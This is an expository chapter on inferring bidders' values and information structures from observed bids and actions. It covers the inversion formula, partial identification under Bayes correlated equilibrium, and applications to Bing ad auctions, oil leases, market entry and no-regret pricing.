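An analyst with records of past auctions sees the bids and wants to infer the bidders' values, whereas a theorist predicts bids from the distribution of values. The analyst needs the values to judge whether the item usually went to the bidder who valued it most, or how much the seller would have earned with a different reserve price.

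### One value for every bid

Independent private values make this easy. Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and let g(b) be its density. A bidder with value v who bids b gains (v − b) G(b) on average. At the best bid, the derivative (v − b) g(b) − G(b) is zero, so

v = b + G(b)/g(b).

In 2000, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong based an estimation method on this *inversion*. The analyst can estimate G and g from the recorded bids without solving for the equilibrium. For example, if two bidders' bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = 2b. A bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6, and the values are uniform between 0 and 1.

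The formula is reliable only if the assumption about information is correct. In an earlier example, each bidder saw only the other's value and bid half of it, which gave the same distribution of bids as when each bidder sees only their own value and bids half of it. The analyst would double each bid and conclude that the item always went to the bidder who valued it more, when it always went to the bidder who valued it less. More data would make her more confident in this wrong conclusion.

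### Three explanations for the same bids

Suppose instead that the two bids are independent and each is below b with probability √(3b), for b up to 1/3. Then G(b)/g(b) = 2b, and the inversion gives a value of 3b. The analyst would conclude that each bidder sees their own value s, which averages 1/3, and bids s/3.

The bidders would make the same bids if s were a signal about a common value instead of their own value. The common value could be the higher of the two signals, as in the worst case for a seller who runs a first-price auction, or it could be the lower one. A bidder with signal s wins when the other signal is below s. If the common value is the lower signal, the item she wins is worth s/3 on average, so she breaks even. She would also break even with a lower bid and lose money with a higher one.

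| What the item is worth | Average worth to the winner | Bidders' total gain | Revenue if the seller posted a price of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidder's own number | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| The higher number, to both | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| The lower number, to both | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

The auction earns 1/6 in every row. An analyst who assumed independent private values would predict that a posted price of 1/3 would earn 0.222, with a tiny margin of error if she had enough data. But the posted price could actually earn anything from zero, with no sales, to twice the auction's revenue.

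### Keeping every distribution that fits

In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Vasilis Syrgkanis, Elie Tamer and Juba Ziani propose keeping every value distribution for which the observed bids could be a BCE. By the equivalence theorem, these are the distributions that could have produced the bids under some information structure. They form the *identified set*, and economists speak of *partial identification* when it contains more than one distribution.

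Take a common value and two bidders. Let h(b_A, b_B) be the observed frequency of each pair of bids, and let x(v | b_A, b_B) be the unknown probability that the item is worth v when the bidders make those bids. Ada's obedience condition is that for each bid b_A and each alternative b′,

Σ h(b_A, b_B) x(v | b_A, b_B) [u_A(b_A, b_B, v) − u_A(b′, b_B, v)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all values and all of Ben's bids. The value distribution is then ψ(v) = Σ h(b_A, b_B) x(v | b_A, b_B), summed over all pairs of bids. A theorist would fix ψ and solve for the bids, but here h is data and ψ is unknown. The conditions are linear either way. Two linear programs give the lowest and highest possible average value, and if no solution exists, the analyst can reject the model.

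In the example above, a common value must average between 1/6 and 1/2. It can't average less than the price, because then bidders would do better not to bid. For the upper limit, let m be the average value. Each bidder could gain m − 1/3 by always bidding 1/3, and together they actually gain m − 1/6. So 2(m − 1/3) ≤ m − 1/6, which gives m ≤ 1/2. The two common-value explanations in the table reach these limits. An analyst who knew only the average price and that the item is never worth more than 1 could rule out only averages above 0.65, using the revenue guarantee for first-price auctions.

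The auctions in the sample can even have different information structures, because a mixture of BCE is also a BCE.

Bids can reveal the average value more precisely than its spread. If both bidders always bid 1/2, a common value must average 1/2, but it could be 1/2 every time or switch between 0 and 1. Simulations by Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani also give accurate estimates of the average value but only loose limits on its spread.

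When bidders know their own values, obedience must hold for each combination of value and bid. Given both bids, a bidder's gain from changing her bid depends only on her own value, so the analyst can't tell how the two values are related. Requiring independence would make the problem nonlinear, because it multiplies unknown probabilities together, but a linear program can still give limits on a single bidder's values. The 2018 draft of *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* argued that a version of the inversion formula recovers independent values whatever else the bidders know. The 2021 version leaves that claim out of its treatment of private values. The formula can fail if bidders with different values make the same bid but expect different rival bids. In the extreme case, both bidders know both values and each bids the lower one, so the analyst learns the lower value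 but only a minimum for the other.

An analyst who knows something about the signals can narrow the set. In one simulation, a common value between 0 and 20 is usually close to 4, and both bidders see a signal within 2 of it. If the analyst knows the signal is that accurate, the set of possible means and standard deviations is much smaller than if she assumes nothing about it. She could also assume a particular distribution for the signal's errors, which keeps the program linear.

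### Estimates from ad auctions and oil leases

With a limited number of auctions, the analyst must also allow for sampling error. The next table shows simulated common-value auctions in which she knows the type of distribution but not its parameter. The last two columns give sets designed to cover the whole identified set 95% of the time.

| Distribution and true parameter | Identified set | Estimate from 500 auctions | Estimate from 100 auctions |
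|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 4 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 3.0 to 5.5 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| Binomial, 0.2 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Geometric, 0.2 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.66 |

To study private values, Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021) use two weeks of auctions for 13 search keywords on Microsoft's Bing, where advertisers bid for several positions on the results page and pay per click. For each keyword, they estimate the average value of a click to each of the three highest bidders, on a scale from 0 to 20.

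| Advertiser | 95% interval with no assumed shape | 95% interval if values follow a truncated normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword 1, third-highest bidder | 3.59 to 4.89 | 4.00 |
| Keyword 0, third-highest bidder | 1.11 to 4.58 | 2.01 |
| Keyword 0, highest bidder | 2.14 to 12.87 | 4.06 to 12.09 |
| Keyword 2, highest bidder | 1.00 to 20 | 7.00 to 19.48 |

Across all 39 cases, the median interval width is about 3.8 when no distribution shape is assumed. Assuming a truncated normal distribution reduces the interval to a single number in 24 of them, but nobody has checked that assumption against the advertisers' actual values.

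Even the wider intervals depend on the extra assumption that once an advertiser's own bid is known, their value is unrelated to the other bids. This assumption makes the program small enough to solve for each advertiser separately. It also accounts for much of the intervals' narrowness, because with finely measured bids each bid would again correspond to one value, as in the inversion formula. The intervals have some width partly because the calculation rounds bids to eleven levels.

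The same method can predict revenue under different rules. If Bing sold only the top position, in a first-price auction between the two highest bidders, revenue would be between 3.84 and 5.19 for keyword 1 but between 0.01 and 10 for keyword 2. These ranges allow the bidders' information to change with the rules. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed in 2019 that adding a few linear constraints can hold that information fixed.

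The common-value application covers 584 auctions of offshore oil tracts with exactly two bidders, whose bids averaged $991 per acre. The 2018 draft assumes that a tract's value per acre follows a normal distribution, cut off at $0 and $40,000. The mean of the underlying normal distribution could be from $0 to about $4,000, and its standard deviation from almost $0 to $6,000. The draft describes these ranges as fairly precise compared with the range of possible values, but an oil company deciding what to bid would probably find them imprecise.

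### Substitutes or complements?

Bergemann and Morris examined the same problem in 2013 for a game with many players in which each player's best action a is a linear function of their expectations:

a = r E[A] + s E[θ] + k.

Here A is the average action, θ is the payoff state, and r is below 1. For example, if firms choose how much to produce, θ could be the strength of demand. Actions are strategic substitutes if r is negative and strategic complements if it is positive.

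Players' expectations are right on average, whatever they know. Averaging both sides therefore gives μ_a = r μ_a + s μ_θ + k, where μ_a and μ_θ are the average action and the average state. The average action is

μ_a = (s μ_θ + k)/(1 − r)

in every BCE. Better information makes players follow the state more closely but doesn't change how much they do on average.

The spread of actions does depend on information. Its standard deviation is

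σ_a = s σ_θ ρ_aθ/(1 − r ρ_aa),

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the state, ρ_aθ is the correlation between a player's action and the state, and ρ_aa is the correlation between two players' actions. An analyst who observes the actions and the state knows everything in these two equations except r, s and k, so she has one unknown too many. Suppose that the state has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, that actions have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and that both correlations are 0.5. Every row of the next table fits these data exactly. Each player sees a private signal and a public one, and both equal the state plus an error.

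| r | s | k | Standard deviation of the private signal's error | Standard deviation of the public signal's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 7 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.12 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.77 | 5 |

In the first row, players want to do the opposite of the others, but their actions are correlated because they rely on a good public signal. In the last row, they have mostly private information, and their actions are correlated because they want to match each other. The analyst can tell that s is positive, since actions rise with the state, but she can't tell whether r is positive or negative.

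An analyst could tell whether actions are complements or substitutes if she knew the information structure exactly, but knowing the minimum information players have can be enough. If she knows that each player has a private signal whose error has a standard deviation of at most 2, then r must be at least 0.17, so actions are complements. If she knows instead that there is a public signal with an error of at most 2.5, then r can't be above −1/3, so actions are substitutes.

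*Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) studies whether an analyst can learn the information structure itself from behaviour. Every information structure produces the same behaviour as some member of a simpler standard class. A regression can recover the relevant features within that class, but the analyst cannot tell from any data on behaviour whether the true structure is the standard one or a more complicated equivalent.

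### Firms deciding where to open

Most empirical work with BCE concerns firms choosing which markets to enter. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, study Italian supermarkets and the large shopping malls that compete with them. They assume only that each firm knows its own profitability and the distribution of its rivals'. The usual alternative is to assume complete information, where every firm knows every other firm's profitability.

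Assuming complete information rules out strong competitive effects that the weaker assumption allows. If two rivals both open in a town and could foresee each other's decisions, each must be profitable despite the other. If they couldn't foresee them, one may have opened because it didn't expect the other, and competition could be hurting both badly.

The assumption about information also affects policy predictions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider removing the mall from markets that have no other supermarket. With complete information, the model predicts a substantial rise in the highest probability of at least two entrants. With the weaker assumption, the number of markets with at least two entrants may or may not increase. Paul Grieco's *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, a 2014 study of American grocery stores, had already found that restrictive assumptions about information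 can give qualitatively misleading predictions.

The weaker assumption can also lead to very imprecise estimates. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* studies where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants, and its BCE sets are so wide that even the signs of many effects are unclear. Requiring that neither chain wants to change its decision after seeing the other's gives much smaller sets. This adds an assumption about behaviour, but the results remain robust to what information the chains have.

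*Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) applies the one-player version of BCE to individual choices among options, and allows each person to have completely different information.

### Bidders who only avoid regret

BCE still requires bidders to respond optimally to whatever they know. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that advertisers on Microsoft's search engine have little regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned them much more. The analyst can calculate a bidder's regret at each possible value and find the values that make it small.

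In Ada's four auctions from the earlier example, the highest rival bids were 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, and she won the last two by bidding 0.5. Always bidding just above 0.3 would also have won two auctions, for 0.4 less in total, so her average regret is at least 0.1 whatever her value. It is exactly 0.1 if her value is between 0.4 and 0.6, but her value was 1, which gives an average regret of 0.2. Choosing the value with the smallest regret is misleading until a learning program's bidding has settled, and four auctions are too few for that.

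Regret-based assumptions seem to suit advertisers. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) predicted bids on Bing better with methods based on regret than with methods that assume bidders are always in equilibrium. Predictions improved further when the model allowed advertisers to care about being seen as well as about profit.

Weaker assumptions about behaviour, like weaker assumptions about information, enlarge the identified set. Suppose two bidders both know the value of an item, which is the same for each of them, and the price averages 0.264. In any BCE the item is worth exactly 0.264. Under no regret it could be worth 1, as in the earlier example of a BCCE.

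*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) uses BCCE to estimate the costs of the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used phones. These sellers change prices often, probably using software. Their estimated costs are $56 to $90 below the prices on centralised resale platforms, and their estimated average markups are $21 to $51 per phone. The pricing programs may still have been learning when the data were collected, and their behaviour may never settle on a single BCCE. The paper therefore bases its margins of error on how quickly the regret of such algorithms must shrink. An analyst who knows more about the algorithms, such as what feedback they receive, can use a faster rate and get a narrower range.
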